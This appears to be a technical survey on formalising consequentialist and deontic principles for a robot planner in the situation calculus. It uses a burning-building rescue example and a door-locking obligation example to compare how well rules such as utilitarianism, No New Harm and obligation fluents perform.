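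The main objection to a strict ranking is that no amount of a lower-ranked value can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Bonnemains and colleagues describe a military drone that can either shield some civilians from a missile and be destroyed, or fly on and destroy the launcher, which threatens an ammunition factory. They consider human lives and goods hardly comparable on a numerical scale, so they rank the field of human facts above the field of goods. Under this ranking, the drone should shield the civilians. But they concede that such a ranking ignores magnitude. In the fire example, the robot would have to let the entire building burn down to spare one employee a bruise.

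*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* also separates outcomes into "utility classes", for cases where one outcome is immeasurably better or worse than another. A modeller could put serious injuries in the top class and bruises in the same class as damage. This seems more sensible than always putting safety first, but someone then has to decide which injuries count as serious.

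Plans usually end with several facts at once, so a ranking of single facts is not enough to compare their outcomes. Bonnemains and colleagues consider two rules for comparing sets of facts. Under EachForOne, set A is preferable to set B if each fact in A is preferable to at least one fact in B. Under OneForEach, A is preferable to B if each fact in B is less preferable than at least one fact in A.

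The harms of [extg] are {injury}, and those of [call, extg] are {injury, damage}. The first set is obviously less bad, but EachForOne ranks neither set above the other, and OneForEach ranks the second higher because it contains damage, which is preferable to injury. The full test of Bonnemains and colleagues also compares the good facts, so here it would return no verdict instead of the wrong one. A rule for comparing harms should at least rank a plan above another that has all the same harms and more, even if, as *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) holds, no way of lifting preferences to a higher level is ultimately "correct".

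### A harm that heals

So far, only the final state has counted, so the first-aid action treat, which makes Injured false, also removes the injury from the score. The plan [extg, treat] scores 0, which is better than any of the fifteen plans. Under this scoring, the robot should leave the employees in the smoke, save the building, and treat the injuries afterwards.

This mistake comes from treating the last state as the whole outcome, not from consequentialism itself. A utilitarian thinks pain is bad when somebody feels it, and the employees felt it.

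The repair is the recording fluent EverInjured, whose successor state axiom is:

EverInjured(do(a, s)) ↔ (Inside(s) ∧ Fire(s) ∧ a ≠ evac) ∨ EverInjured(s)

If we move the whole penalty of 10 from Injured to EverInjured, [extg] and [extg, treat] both score −10, and the robot has no reason to treat anybody. So we have to split the penalty. With 6 for having been hurt and 4 for still being hurt, [extg] scores −10, [extg, treat] scores −6, and [evac, extg] is best at −3. If the split is 2 and 8 instead, [extg, treat] scores −2 and is best again.

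The repair requires another number that somebody has to justify, and each harm that can heal needs its own recording fluent and axiom. The fluent also adds to the states a planner has to tell apart, since a healthy employee who was once hurt is now in a different state from one who never was. A yes-or-no record doesn't show how often the harm occurred or how long it lasted, and the modeller would need a counter for that.

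### Values over whole histories

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the entire course of a plan. It expresses values in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes how facts change over a sequence of states. Gφ means that φ is true from now until the end of the sequence, and Fφ means that φ is true at some point. For the fire, three values would be G¬Injured, G¬Damaged and F¬Fire. The plan [extg, treat] violates G¬Injured because the employees are injured after extg, even though they later recover.

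The situation calculus can express the same thing with the history relation:

(∀s′). s′ ⊑ do(π, S₀) → ¬Injured(s′)

This is true if nobody is injured at any stage of plan π. The value now depends on the situation rather than the state, so two plans that end in the same state can receive different verdicts. With EverInjured, equal states still get equal verdicts, but only because the modeller has recorded past injuries in the state.

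Grandi and colleagues arrange the values in levels of priority. One plan is better than another if, at the highest level where they satisfy different values, it satisfies every value that the other does and at least one more. If all three fire values are on one level, [evac, extg] and [extg] are incomparable, since the first satisfies G¬Injured and F¬Fire and the second satisfies G¬Damaged and F¬Fire. They also define a variant that counts the satisfied values, under which the two plans tie at two each. If G¬Injured is alone on the top level, [evac, extg] is better. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses the same kind of ranked list for several agents who share their values.

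The paper's own example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds somebody in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's highest value is never being dangerous, and its second is never being annoying. Its goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay, can rank below both values or between them. If they rank below both, the robot asks the person to move. If they rank between them, as for an urgent delivery, it sounds the horn, but not near the theatre.

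Even here, Grandi and colleagues use recording facts. Their propositions "annoyed", "dangerous" and "delayed" record what the robot has done, and no action makes them false again. Their formulas refer to states, not actions, so the state has to record that the horn was sounded. For these three propositions, checking the last state would have been enough.

### Degrees of harm

Grandi and colleagues admit that their system is less suited to values that a plan satisfies by degrees. A formula such as G¬Injured is either true or false of a history, so it is false both when one employee has a bruise and when twelve have burns. Limarga and colleagues make the same simplification for harmful sentences and leave degrees of harm to future work.

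Suppose the fire has trapped three employees beyond the robot's reach, so every plan ends with at least three people hurt and some end with all twelve hurt. If Injured is the only harmful sentence, every candidate contains it, so the harm-based principles would excuse it and treat three injuries and twelve alike.

A modeller can avoid this without a goodness function by marking a series of sentences as harmful: hurt(s) ≥ 1, hurt(s) ≥ 2, and so on up to 12. Every candidate plan contains the first three harms, so the principles allow them. A plan that hurts a fourth person contains a harm that other candidates avoid. The series grades plans by the number of injuries without weighing injury against damage, and a second series could grade the severity of the injuries. This method becomes unwieldy for quantities like damage in euros, because it would need a sentence for every amount that matters.

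In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) use degrees as thresholds. Each agent gives every value a weight and accepts a proposition only if it scores at least that weight on each value. Suppose "employees are injured" scores 1 for safety on a scale of 1 to 3. An employee who gives safety a weight of 3 rejects it, but an owner who gives safety a weight of 1 can accept it if it also meets the owner's thresholds for other values. A high score for property can't make up for a low score for safety, because Wyner and colleagues never add the two. But all propositions that fall short are equally unacceptable, so if "employees are dead" also scores below 3 for safety, the employee's threshold doesn't distinguish it from "employees are injured".

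## Encoding consequentialist principles as selection rules

Limarga and colleagues write each moral principle as a selection rule, a function that takes the set of candidates, Π, and the initial situation and returns a subset of Π. Two of their five rules are based on the goodness function and three on the list of harmful sentences. In the formulas below, state(π) is the state in which plan π ends, and goodness(π) is the goodness of that state.

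### Two rules based on goodness

Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other candidate ends in a better state:

Utilitarianism(Π) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}

With our penalties of 10 for injury, 3 for damage and 4 for a burning fire, the best score among the fifteen plans is −3. Utilitarianism therefore permits [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call] and [evac, call, extg].

The words "for all π′" range over plans, which might seem to go beyond first-order logic. But a plan carried out from S₀ corresponds to a situation, and situations are among the things that the quantifiers of the situation calculus range over. If Cand(s) means that the history s is a candidate, the rule becomes an ordinary formula:

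Permitted(s) ↔ Cand(s) ∧ (∀s′)(Cand(s′) → goodness(s) ≥ goodness(s′))

For the fire, Cand(s) can simply be executable(s) ∧ s ≠ S₀, which is true of exactly our fifteen plans.

Limarga and colleagues call the other rule Hedonism:

Hedonism(Π) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) > goodness(S₀)}

This rule permits every plan that ends in a better state than the initial one. Its name is misleading because hedonism, in philosophy, is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and the rule has nothing to do with pleasure.

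Limarga and colleagues take the idea from Berreby and colleagues, whose principle of Benefits vs. Costs forbids an action only if its bad consequences outweigh its good ones. In the medical example, the treatments Alpha, Beta and Gamma have totals of −5, 5 and 20, so this principle permits both Beta and Gamma, while utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Berreby and colleagues distinguish principles for comparing an action with its alternatives from principles for judging each action by itself. Hedonism is the only one of the five rules that doesn't depend on the other candidates.

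In the fire example, the initial situation scores −4, and only three plans score higher, each at −3. Hedonism and Utilitarianism therefore permit the same three plans.

### The initial state as a baseline

This agreement depends on the numbers. If we lower the penalty for a burning fire from 4 to 2, the initial situation scores −2, while the three best plans still score −3 because the fire is out when they end. Utilitarianism still permits those three plans, but Hedonism now permits none.

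These three plans remove a fire and leave some damage, so they improve on the initial state only if a burning fire has a larger penalty than damage. The penalty for injury makes no difference, because nobody was hurt at the start and the robot therefore gets no credit for preventing the injuries.

Changing the goodness function doesn't necessarily help. Limarga and colleagues apply Hedonism to their own version of the fire with three measures of goodness, and it permits nothing under any of them. One measure is the number of uninjured employees. Everybody is unhurt when the robot arrives, so no plan can raise that number. Hedonism is a poor guide in an emergency because it gives no credit for preventing harm.

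The baseline can also be too lenient. Suppose the building has sprinklers that would put out the fire before it did any harm, so doing nothing would lead to a score of 0. If the robot instead smashes its way to the fire and puts it out, leaving damage with a penalty of 3, the result is still better than the initial score of −4, so Hedonism permits the plan.

The strict inequality causes a smaller problem. In a building where nothing can be improved, no plan ends in a better state than the initial one, so Hedonism forbids every plan, including doing nothing. Benefits vs. Costs avoids this because it permits an action whose total is zero. Replacing > with ≥ would also avoid it, but would leave the baseline unchanged.

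A better baseline is what would happen if the robot merely waited. It would then incur all three penalties, for a score of −17. Thirteen of the fifteen plans score higher, and the other two, [call] and [call, evac], score the same as waiting. These results don't change when the penalty for the fire falls to 2, because the lower penalty also applies to [wait]. With this baseline, the robot also gets credit for the injuries it prevents.

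However, the thirteen plans include [call, extg, evac], which ends with the employees hurt and the building damaged. Doing better than inaction is a very low standard when inaction is disastrous. Comparing a plan with [wait] can establish that the robot did some good, but to establish that it did enough, we also need to compare the plan with the other plans.

### Three rules based on harm

The remaining rules apply the same test to each harmful sentence φ. A plan passes the test if φ does not follow from its final state, or if φ follows from the final state of every candidate:

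Pass(π, φ) ≝ state(π) ⊬ φ, or state(π′) ⊢ φ for all π′ ∈ Π

The sign ⊢ means "entails". The second half of the test excuses a harm that no candidate avoids. The rules differ only in which harmful sentences they test:

NoNewHarm(Π) = {π ∈ Π | Pass(π, φ) for every harmful φ with state(S₀) ⊬ φ}

RemoveHarm(Π) = {π ∈ Π | Pass(π, φ) for every harmful φ with state(S₀) ⊢ φ}

HarmAvoidance(Π) = {π ∈ Π | Pass(π, φ) for every harmful φ}

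No New Harm forbids a plan from ending with a harm that was absent at the start, unless every candidate plan ends with it. Remove Harm requires a plan to remove a harm present at the start, unless no candidate does so. Limarga and colleagues motivate this second rule with the example of somebody who sees a drowning child and decides not to help. They compare Harm Avoidance, which combines both rules, to Asimov's first law of robotics.

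With a finite list of harmful sentences, each rule becomes a set of first-order conditions, one for each sentence. For example, nobody is injured in S₀, so under No New Harm a candidate s has to satisfy this condition:

Injured(s) → (∀s′)(Cand(s′) → Injured(s′))

The number of plans that each rule permits depends on which sentences the modeller marks as harmful:

| Harmful sentences | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
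|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Fire | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Injured, Fire | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Injured, Damaged | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The five plans in the first row are those that begin with evac, and the eleven in the second are those that contain extg. When injury and fire are both harmful, Harm Avoidance permits the three plans in both groups. Utilitarianism permits the same three, but Harm Avoidance doesn't require anyone to choose penalties.

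In every row, the plans that Harm Avoidance permits are exactly those that both of the other rules permit. Limarga and colleagues prove one half of this, that Harm Avoidance permits nothing that either of the others forbids. The other half is just as easy. Suppose that No New Harm and Remove Harm both permit π, and take any harmful φ. Either φ follows from the initial state or it doesn't. If it does, π passes the test for φ because Remove Harm permits π. If it doesn't, π passes because No New Harm permits π. So π passes for every harmful φ, which is what Harm Avoidance requires. Hence:

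HarmAvoidance(Π) = NoNewHarm(Π) ∩ RemoveHarm(Π)

The proof assumes that both rules start from the same set Π. Applying one rule only to the plans the other permits can give a different result, because the rule applied first takes priority. Suppose the robot has battery power for only one action, so that the candidates are [evac], [extg] and [call], and that injury and fire are harmful. No New Harm permits only [evac] and Remove Harm permits only [extg], so Harm Avoidance permits nothing. But if we apply No New Harm first, [evac] is the only plan left. The fire is then burning at the end of every remaining plan, so leaving it burning no longer violates Remove Harm, and [evac] is permitted. If we apply Remove Harm first, the result is [extg].

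No New Harm also uses the same baseline as Hedonism. If the robot puts out the fire and then lights it again, the building is burning at the end, as it was at the start, so No New Harm permits the plan even if fire is on the list of harms. Lindner and colleagues note that Weld and Etzioni's 1994 do-no-harm principle likewise permits a final harm that was present initially. The version by Lindner and colleagues forbids removing a harm only to bring it back. In the situation calculus, Remove Harm also forbids the plan to relight the fire, which is a good reason not to use No New Harm alone.

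### Which plans are on the list

When injury and damage are both harmful, No New Harm permits none of the fifteen plans. The rule excuses a harm only if no candidate plan avoids it. Some plans avoid the injury and others avoid the damage, so neither harm is excused, yet no plan avoids both. The rule considers each harm separately, but it should also take into account whether any single plan avoids them all.

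Adding the empty plan to the candidates makes it the only permissible plan, because it ends in S₀, before either harm has occurred. A harm counts as new only if it is absent from S₀, so No New Harm permits the empty plan in every scenario. Including the empty plan also means that some candidate always avoids every new harm, so the excuse for unavoidable harms never applies. If we represent inaction by [wait] instead, waiting leads to both harms and there is still no permissible plan.

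Removing plans matters just as much. If we remove the five plans that begin with extg, all ten remaining plans end in damage, so damage counts as unavoidable and No New Harm permits the five plans that begin with evac. If we remove those five instead, injury counts as unavoidable, and the rule permits the plans that begin with extg. If we remove both groups, only the five plans that begin with call are left. Each of them ends with both harms, so both count as unavoidable. The rule then permits all five, the worst plans in the example, because no better plan is listed.

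The plans utilitarianism selects also depend on the candidates. Of the five plans that begin with call, it would choose the three that put out the fire, which score −13. That is still a bad result, although a reader can partly tell this from the score.

This could easily happen in practice, because a planning program often stops searching before it has found every plan. Whether a harm counts as avoidable shouldn't depend on how long the planner ran. One remedy is to judge the excuse against everything the robot could do, whether or not a planner has found it. One of Pagnucco and colleagues' proposals goes some way towards this by considering all the action sequences that lead to the goal. In the formula for injury above, the modeller can replace Cand(s′) with executable(s′) ∧ s′ ≠ S₀. The theory then determines which harms are avoidable, so an incomplete list of plans can no longer excuse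 a harm.

### Dilemma or mistake?

No New Harm still permits none of the plans in the full set of fifteen. The rule may be at fault, or the robot may be in a true moral dilemma, where everything it could do is wrong.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, observe that consequentialist theories normally do not allow dilemmas in which every plan is impermissible. Utilitarianism always permits at least one plan from a finite set, because even among terrible plans one is the least bad. The harm-based rules can forbid every plan. Lindner and colleagues define an "Asimovian principle" that closely resembles Harm Avoidance, and it permits no plan in the trolley problem. Diverting the tram kills one man and doing nothing kills five others, so each option causes deaths that the other would avoid.

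According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict between two requirements is a genuine dilemma only if neither overrides the other. Socrates thought it wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. Returning what one has borrowed conflicts here with protecting people, but protecting people clearly matters more. The fire seems to be a similar case. Hurting the employees is worse than damaging the building, so the robot should start with evac. The verdict is empty only because of a flaw in the encoding, which lists harmful sentences without ranking them.

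The modeller can correct it by testing one harm at a time, starting with the worst. With injury alone on the list, No New Harm leaves the five plans that begin with evac. All five end in damage, so the rule permits all of them when we then test for damage. If we start with at least one plan, only testing several harms together can leave none. When we test one harm at a time, either some remaining plan avoids the harm and survives each stage, or none does and they all survive.

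Ranking harms doesn't help when they are equally bad. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. In a milder version, Ann and Bob are trapped in separate rooms, and the robot has time to reach only one of them. If Injured(Ann) and Injured(Bob) are the harmful sentences, No New Harm forbids the robot to save Ann, to save Bob or to wait.

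Opponents of dilemmas reply that the agent in such a case is required only to save one or the other. We can get this result by grading the harm by numbers, as with the three employees trapped beyond the robot's reach, and marking "at least one person is hurt" and "at least two people are hurt" as harmful instead. The rule then permits either rescue and forbids waiting, because only the second injury is avoidable. But if the modeller marks only "somebody is hurt", the rule permits waiting as well. Whether the robot faces a dilemma thus depends on how the modeller words the harms, so finding that the rule permits no plan is weak evidence of a true dilemma until somebody has tried the other wordings.

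Defenders of dilemmas could object that counting the injured leaves out Bob's own claim to be rescued. They often appeal to the guilt people feel after such choices, and argue that guilt is appropriate only if one has done wrong. Their opponents answer that regret is enough. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without sufficient anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. A plan checker can accommodate both sides by permitting the rescue of Ann and still reporting Bob's injury as a harm.

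We can also ask whether the robot should be held responsible for both harms. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* argues that the debate could be settled by asking whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something. An agent can usually respect a ban on doing harm by not acting, but it may have no way to respect a ban on allowing harm. In our example, the fire hurts the employees and damages the building, and the robot only fails to prevent one or the other. Limarga and colleagues introduce No New Harm as a principle against being directly responsible for harm, but their formula tests only whether the harm is present at the end, so it prohibits allowing harm as strictly as doing it. Someone who rejects absolute prohibitions on allowing harm would have no reason to accept the verdict that no plan is permissible.

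Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no feasible action is permissible. He argues that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. A selection rule that permits no plan creates a prohibition dilemma, but it also creates an obligation dilemma, since every action then trivially counts as obligatory. A modeller can avoid the obligation dilemma by adding the condition that nothing is obligatory unless at least one plan is permissible.

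Baum and colleagues treat moral principles as filters on a machine's options and keep only the options that survive all the filters of the highest rank. If the machine may perform only permissible actions and must never stop operating, its designers have to choose principles that always leave at least one option. Baum and colleagues also mention a looser method, which keeps an option if any relevant principle permits it. If the robot has power for only one action, this method lets it either evacuate the employees or put out the fire. But when the harms are injury and damage, the method fails because Remove Harm permits every option, even though No New Harm excludes them all. A robot that stops in a burning building has in effect chosen [wait], so if no option survives, it should at least apply a second rule, such as the one-at-a-time test, or call a human.

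### When no plan is best

Utilitarianism can also fail to permit anything, for a different reason. Suppose that the robot can comfort the employees at any time and as often as it likes, and that each comforting adds 1 to the goodness of the outcome. A numerical fluent keeps count:

comforts(do(a, s)) = n ↔ (a = comfort ∧ n = comforts(s) + 1) ∨ (a ≠ comfort ∧ n = comforts(s))

The plan [evac, extg] followed by n comfortings scores n − 3, and adding another comforting raises the score to n − 2. Another comforting would also improve every other plan, so no plan is at least as good as all the rest, and Utilitarianism permits none. Limarga and colleagues state that Utilitarianism always permits something if there are any candidates, but this holds only when some candidate has the highest score, which is guaranteed when the set of candidates is finite.

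Even with a ceiling on the total, there is still no best plan. If the first comforting adds 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, the total stays below 1, and the scores approach −2 without reaching it. Stopping early, however, lowers the score very little.

This problem comes from a quantity that can grow without limit, not merely from having infinitely many plans. The robot also has infinitely many plans, since it can wait any number of times, but its five yes-or-no fluents allow at most 32 states, and one of the states it can reach must be at least as good as all the others. The planning formalism of Lindner and colleagues also avoids the problem, because each of its variables has finitely many values.

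One reply is satisficing, which permits any plan that is good enough:

Satisficing(Π) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) ≥ t}

The threshold t is another number that needs justification. In their version of the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions with both good and bad effects, Lindner and colleagues require the final state to have a utility above zero, which they describe as a weaker form of utilitarianism. Our original scale has only penalties, so none of the fifteen plans would meet this requirement. A threshold of −8 would permit the five plans that begin with evac, including [evac], which leaves the fire burning although the robot could put it out without making anybody worse off. Satisficing guarantees an answer in the comforting example, but it doesn't require a better plan even when one is easy to carry out.

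The other reply is to limit the length of the plans. With finitely many actions and at most H steps, there are finitely many plans, so one must be best. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) combines the two replies by requiring the net utility of an action, summed over time up to a horizon H, to exceed a threshold γ.

For H = 3, the best plans are [evac, extg, comfort] and [evac, comfort, extg], both scoring −2. A larger H adds more comfort actions in the middle or at the end, but every best plan still begins with evac. The robot can therefore choose its first action even if nobody can say exactly what the horizon should be. If the first action changed with H, choosing the horizon would be a moral decision that somebody had to defend.

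The horizon must also stay fixed as the robot acts. If the robot instead replans three steps ahead after each step, it may put off extinguishing the fire forever. After evac, putting out the fire immediately is no better than comforting somebody first, since the damage is already done and both plans end with the fire out. The robot may therefore comfort somebody first, and do the same each time it replans. It would then never perform extg, even though every plan includes it.

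A limit on plan length that comes from the domain is better than one the modeller picks for convenience. If every action uses one unit of battery charge and no action is possible without charge, the robot can perform no more actions than it has units of charge at the start. The set of executable plans is then finite, so a best plan exists.

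## Encoding prohibitions and obligations

The selection rules so far grade the state in which a plan ends. To encode a duty about conduct, we have to examine every step. Suppose that the robot smothers fires with carbon dioxide, and that a safety code forbids it to release the gas while anybody is inside:

Forbidden(a, s) ↔ a = extg ∧ Inside(s)

A plan is permissible under the code if and only if no action in its history was forbidden at the moment when the robot performed it:

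Clean(s) ≝ (∀a, s′). do(a, s′) ⊑ s → ¬Forbidden(a, s′)

This is the definition of an executable situation with ¬Forbidden in place of Poss. The plan [call, extg, evac] fails because extg begins in do(call, S₀), where the employees are still inside. Eight of our fifteen plans pass: the five that begin with evac, plus [call], [call, evac] and [call, evac, extg].

The plan [call] passes although it leaves everybody in a burning building. A prohibition only rules actions out, so we will need an obligation that requires the robot to rescue people.

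Forbidden can be an ordinary predicate because the situation calculus treats actions as things that a formula can refer to. Lokhorst (1996), in *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, defends this approach against the more usual one, which adds operators for "ought" and "may" to the logic. Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of deontic logic, tried deontic predicates first but gave them up because he could not see how to put one permission inside another. Lokhorst gives each permission a name so that another permission can refer to it. His system can express, for example, that one person may permit another to use the copier. In our version, the argument s also lets a prohibition lapse, here as soon as the building is empty.

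### Values attached to actions

Lindner and colleagues encode deontology by giving every action an intrinsic value u(a). Their deontological principle permits a plan if and only if u(a) ≥ 0 for each action in it. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever has the value 0. In a variant, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into the path of the tram, and pushing has the value −1. The principle therefore permits [pull] and forbids [push], although each plan saves five people and kills one. The principle does not add up the values, so a good action cannot make up for a bad one, and any negative value rules out a plan, whether it is −1 or −100.

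An action's value is the same in every situation. If extg has a negative value, only the four plans that never put out the fire pass. If its value is 0 and the other two actions are also neutral, all fifteen plans pass. Neither result matches the safety code. The modeller can get the right eight plans by splitting extg into two actions, one possible only in an occupied building and the other only in an empty one, and giving just the first a negative value. With Forbidden(a, s), the modeller can put the condition in the prohibition instead and keep a single action.

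### A wrong act or an impossible one

The modeller could also put the safety code into the precondition axiom:

Poss(extg, s) ↔ Fire(s) ∧ ¬Inside(s)

The seven plans that break the code are then not executable, so any existing planning program will produce only plans that comply with it, without needing any ethical reasoning of its own. This solution is dependable and takes little work when there is something a machine must never do.

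But the theory can no longer describe a violation. If the robot releases the gas on somebody, through a fault or on a human's order, the axioms imply that this history could not have happened. Nobody can then use the theory to work out who broke the rule or what the robot should do next. If no executable plan reaches a goal, the theory also doesn't show whether the robot is unable to reach it or merely not allowed to.

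The placement also affects other principles. When injury and damage both count as harms, No New Harm permits none of the fifteen plans. The new precondition removes the plans that begin with extg, and No New Harm then permits the five that begin with evac. This may well be the right result, since a robot should hardly be blamed for damage it could have prevented only by gassing people. However, the modeller should reach it by deciding that forbidden plans don't count as alternatives, not as a side effect of where an axiom is placed.

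If Forbidden is a separate predicate, the modeller can either remove the forbidden plans before applying No New Harm, which gives the five plans, or apply both tests to the full set, which gives none.

Claßen and Delgrande keep violations describable in another way. A numerical fluent, ideal(s), starts at 0, and each action raises it by an amount that depends on how bad the action is:

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

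No action lowers ideal(s), so a later good deed doesn't cancel a violation. A planning program can look for the plan with the lowest total. If we set bad(a, s) to 1 for forbidden actions and 0 for the rest, ideal(s) counts the violations, and Clean(s) is equivalent to ideal(s) = 0. Unlike Clean(s), which is only true or false, the count can still rank plans when all of them break a rule.

### Innocent steps, forbidden sequence

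Testing one step at a time may seem too narrow, because a sequence can be wrong even if each of its actions would be innocent alone. Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren discuss such sequences in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), a conference volume edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues. It is commonly forbidden to drink and then drive, but not to drive and then drink. They also borrow the case of Kwame, who may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10, and gives one £1 and the other £10.

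Forbidden(a, s) can deal with the drinking because s is a history:

Forbidden(drive, s) ↔ (∃s′). do(drink, s′) ⊑ s

Driving is forbidden once the agent has drunk. (A realistic rule would let the prohibition lapse after some hours.)

Kwame's case is harder. He has an obligation to bring something about, namely that his daughters have equal amounts by the end. Forbidding him to give the second daughter a different amount from the first doesn't capture this. If he did so, then noticed the inequality and gave the first daughter another £9, both girls would have £10 and nobody would have a complaint, yet the plan would still contain a forbidden step.

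In another of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve is penalized only if she takes infinitely many of them. Every situation is a finite history, so none contains the offence, and no test on situations can detect it. This limit doesn't matter for plans, which are finite, but it would matter for a program meant to run forever.

### What ought to be done and what ought to be

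Philosophers distinguish what somebody ought to do from what ought to be the case. If an employee locks the door, that satisfies "The door ought to be locked", which is about the state of the world, but not "The robot ought to lock the door", which is about the robot's action. The predicate Forbidden belongs to the first kind, about what somebody ought to do, while most work on obligations in the situation calculus began with the second.

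The central device goes back to Demolombe and Herzig's *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, which adapted an existing treatment of knowledge. In that treatment, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation that might, for all the agent knows, be the actual one. For obligation, the relation O(s′, s) picks out the situations s′ in which things are as they ought to be from the standpoint of s. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2025), in *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus*, use it to define obligation:

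Oblg(φ, s) ≝ (∀s′). O(s′, s) → φ[s′]

Here φ is a formula without its situation arguments, and φ[s′] is φ with s′ as those arguments. Suppose O relates s to three situations. If the door is locked in all three and the lights are on in only one, the door ought to be locked, and the lights may be on or off.

Under this definition, if O relates s to no situation, everything is obligatory in s, including contradictions, so the modeller should require at least one alternative. The definition also implies that if the robot ought to mail a letter, it ought to mail the letter or burn it, because "the letter is mailed or burned" is true wherever "the letter is mailed" is true. This old puzzle is one reason Claßen and Delgrande call a course of action obligatory only if it covers all of the best options and nothing else.

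Earlier versions ranked the alternatives by how ideal they were and counted only the best. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) drops the ranking, which brings the definition closer to textbook deontic logic. The intended application is legal contracts, where signing or delivering something creates duties.

Actions then fall into three groups: those that create an obligation, those that end one, and those that leave all obligations unchanged. Kalala and colleagues note that the parallel with knowledge is incomplete. An agent that looks at a door learns whether it is locked or not, but an action that creates an obligation always makes the positive statement obligatory, rather than its negation.

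A modeller with few duties can do without O. Pozos-Parra and Demolombe, in *The Chisholm paradox and the situation calculus*, use obligation fluents, which have successor state axioms of their own. For a duty to lock the door after unlocking it, such an axiom could be:

MustLock(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock ∨ (MustLock(s) ∧ a ≠ lock)

This is easy to write and avoids the puzzle about the letter, since MustLock has only the consequences the modeller gives it. But this also means the theory can't derive further duties from it. If the door ought to be locked and the lights ought to be off, Oblg makes the combination obligatory, while two separate fluents have no logical connection.

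### Types of obligation

Duties also differ in when they must be fulfilled. Kalala and colleagues adopt a classification from work on business rules and express it in the situation calculus. The examples here come from our building.

| Type | What the duty requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | φ in a single situation | The exit is clear when the alarm sounds |
| Achievement | φ at least once in an interval | The employees are out before the roof falls in |
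| Maintenance | φ throughout an interval | The exit stays clear during the evacuation |
| Perdurant | φ by a deadline, though the duty outlasts the deadline | The robot files a report by noon, and still owes it at one o'clock |

Achievement duties are either pre-emptive or non-pre-emptive. A pre-emptive duty counts as fulfilled if φ was already true before the duty arose, as when somebody pays a bill in advance. A non-pre-emptive duty requires φ to be true after the duty has arisen.

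An achievement duty requiring the employees to be outside by the end of the plan would have excluded [call], leaving seven of the eight plans that satisfy the safety code.

In an ordinary basic action theory, the effects and preconditions of an action depend only on the situation in which it begins, which is not enough for most of these duties. Whether the exit stayed clear throughout the evacuation, for example, depends on every situation since the evacuation started. Kalala and colleagues therefore use a "non-Markovian" version of the calculus, developed by Alfredo Gabaldon, whose axioms may refer to earlier situations in the same history. The alternative is to use a recording fluent like EverInjured.

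Their formulas need some repair before anybody uses them. The definition of a maintenance obligation says both that φ is obligatory throughout the interval and that φ is true throughout. If the exit is blocked for a moment, it follows that there was no maintenance obligation, so nobody can break one. This is the same fault as putting a prohibition into Poss. For punctual duties, the test for a violation is just ¬φ[s], so an unlocked door counts as a violation even if nobody had a duty to lock it. A better test requires the duty to be in force and unfulfilled. For a maintenance duty from s₁ to s₂ it would be:

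(∃s). s₁ ⊑ s ⊑ s₂ ∧ Oblg(φ, s) ∧ ¬φ[s]

The test for a non-pre-emptive duty joins two conditions with "and" but should use "if … then". As printed, it requires every situation to lie between s₁ and s₂, so it never detects a violation.

### A door to lock

Kalala and colleagues use the running example of a door that an agent must lock again after opening it. At the start, the door is locked and there are no obligations. At time 20, the agent sets a credential, which creates no obligation. At time 30, it unlocks the door, and the obligation to get the door locked begins. At time 40, it locks the door, and the obligation ends.

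The duty to lock the door must be a non-pre-emptive achievement duty. It can't be a punctual or maintenance duty, because the door is unlocked when the duty begins, so the agent would break the duty by incurring it. It can't be pre-emptive, because the door was locked at the start, so the duty would be fulfilled before it arose. It also needs a deadline, or the agent could put it off forever.

Let the deadline be 30 units of time after the unlocking. (We also simplify the axioms, in which a separate button releases the door.) The fluent Late records a missed deadline:

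Late(do(a, s)) ↔ Late(s) ∨ (∃s′, t)(do(unlock(t), s′) ⊑ s ∧ time(a) > t + 30 ∧ (∀s″)(do(unlock(t), s′) ⊑ s″ ⊑ s → ¬Locked(s″)))

The robot is late if it was already late, or if it unlocked the door more than 30 units ago and the door has not been locked in any situation since. Evaluating the formula means searching the history twice, first to find the unlocking and then to check whether the door was locked afterwards.

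The plan [unlock(30), lock(40)] fulfils the duty. In [unlock(30), lock(70)] the robot misses the deadline of 60, and Late stays true even though the door ends up locked. If the duty is perdurant, the robot must still lock the door after the deadline, and doing so at 70 ends the duty without undoing the breach. In [unlock(30), wait(70)] the robot is late and the duty is still outstanding.

The plan [unlock(30)] leaves the door unlocked, but it stops at time 30, before the deadline, so Late stays false. As in the fire example, the plan looks better than it should because it ends too early. The check must either extend every plan past the last deadline or also reject plans that end with a duty outstanding.

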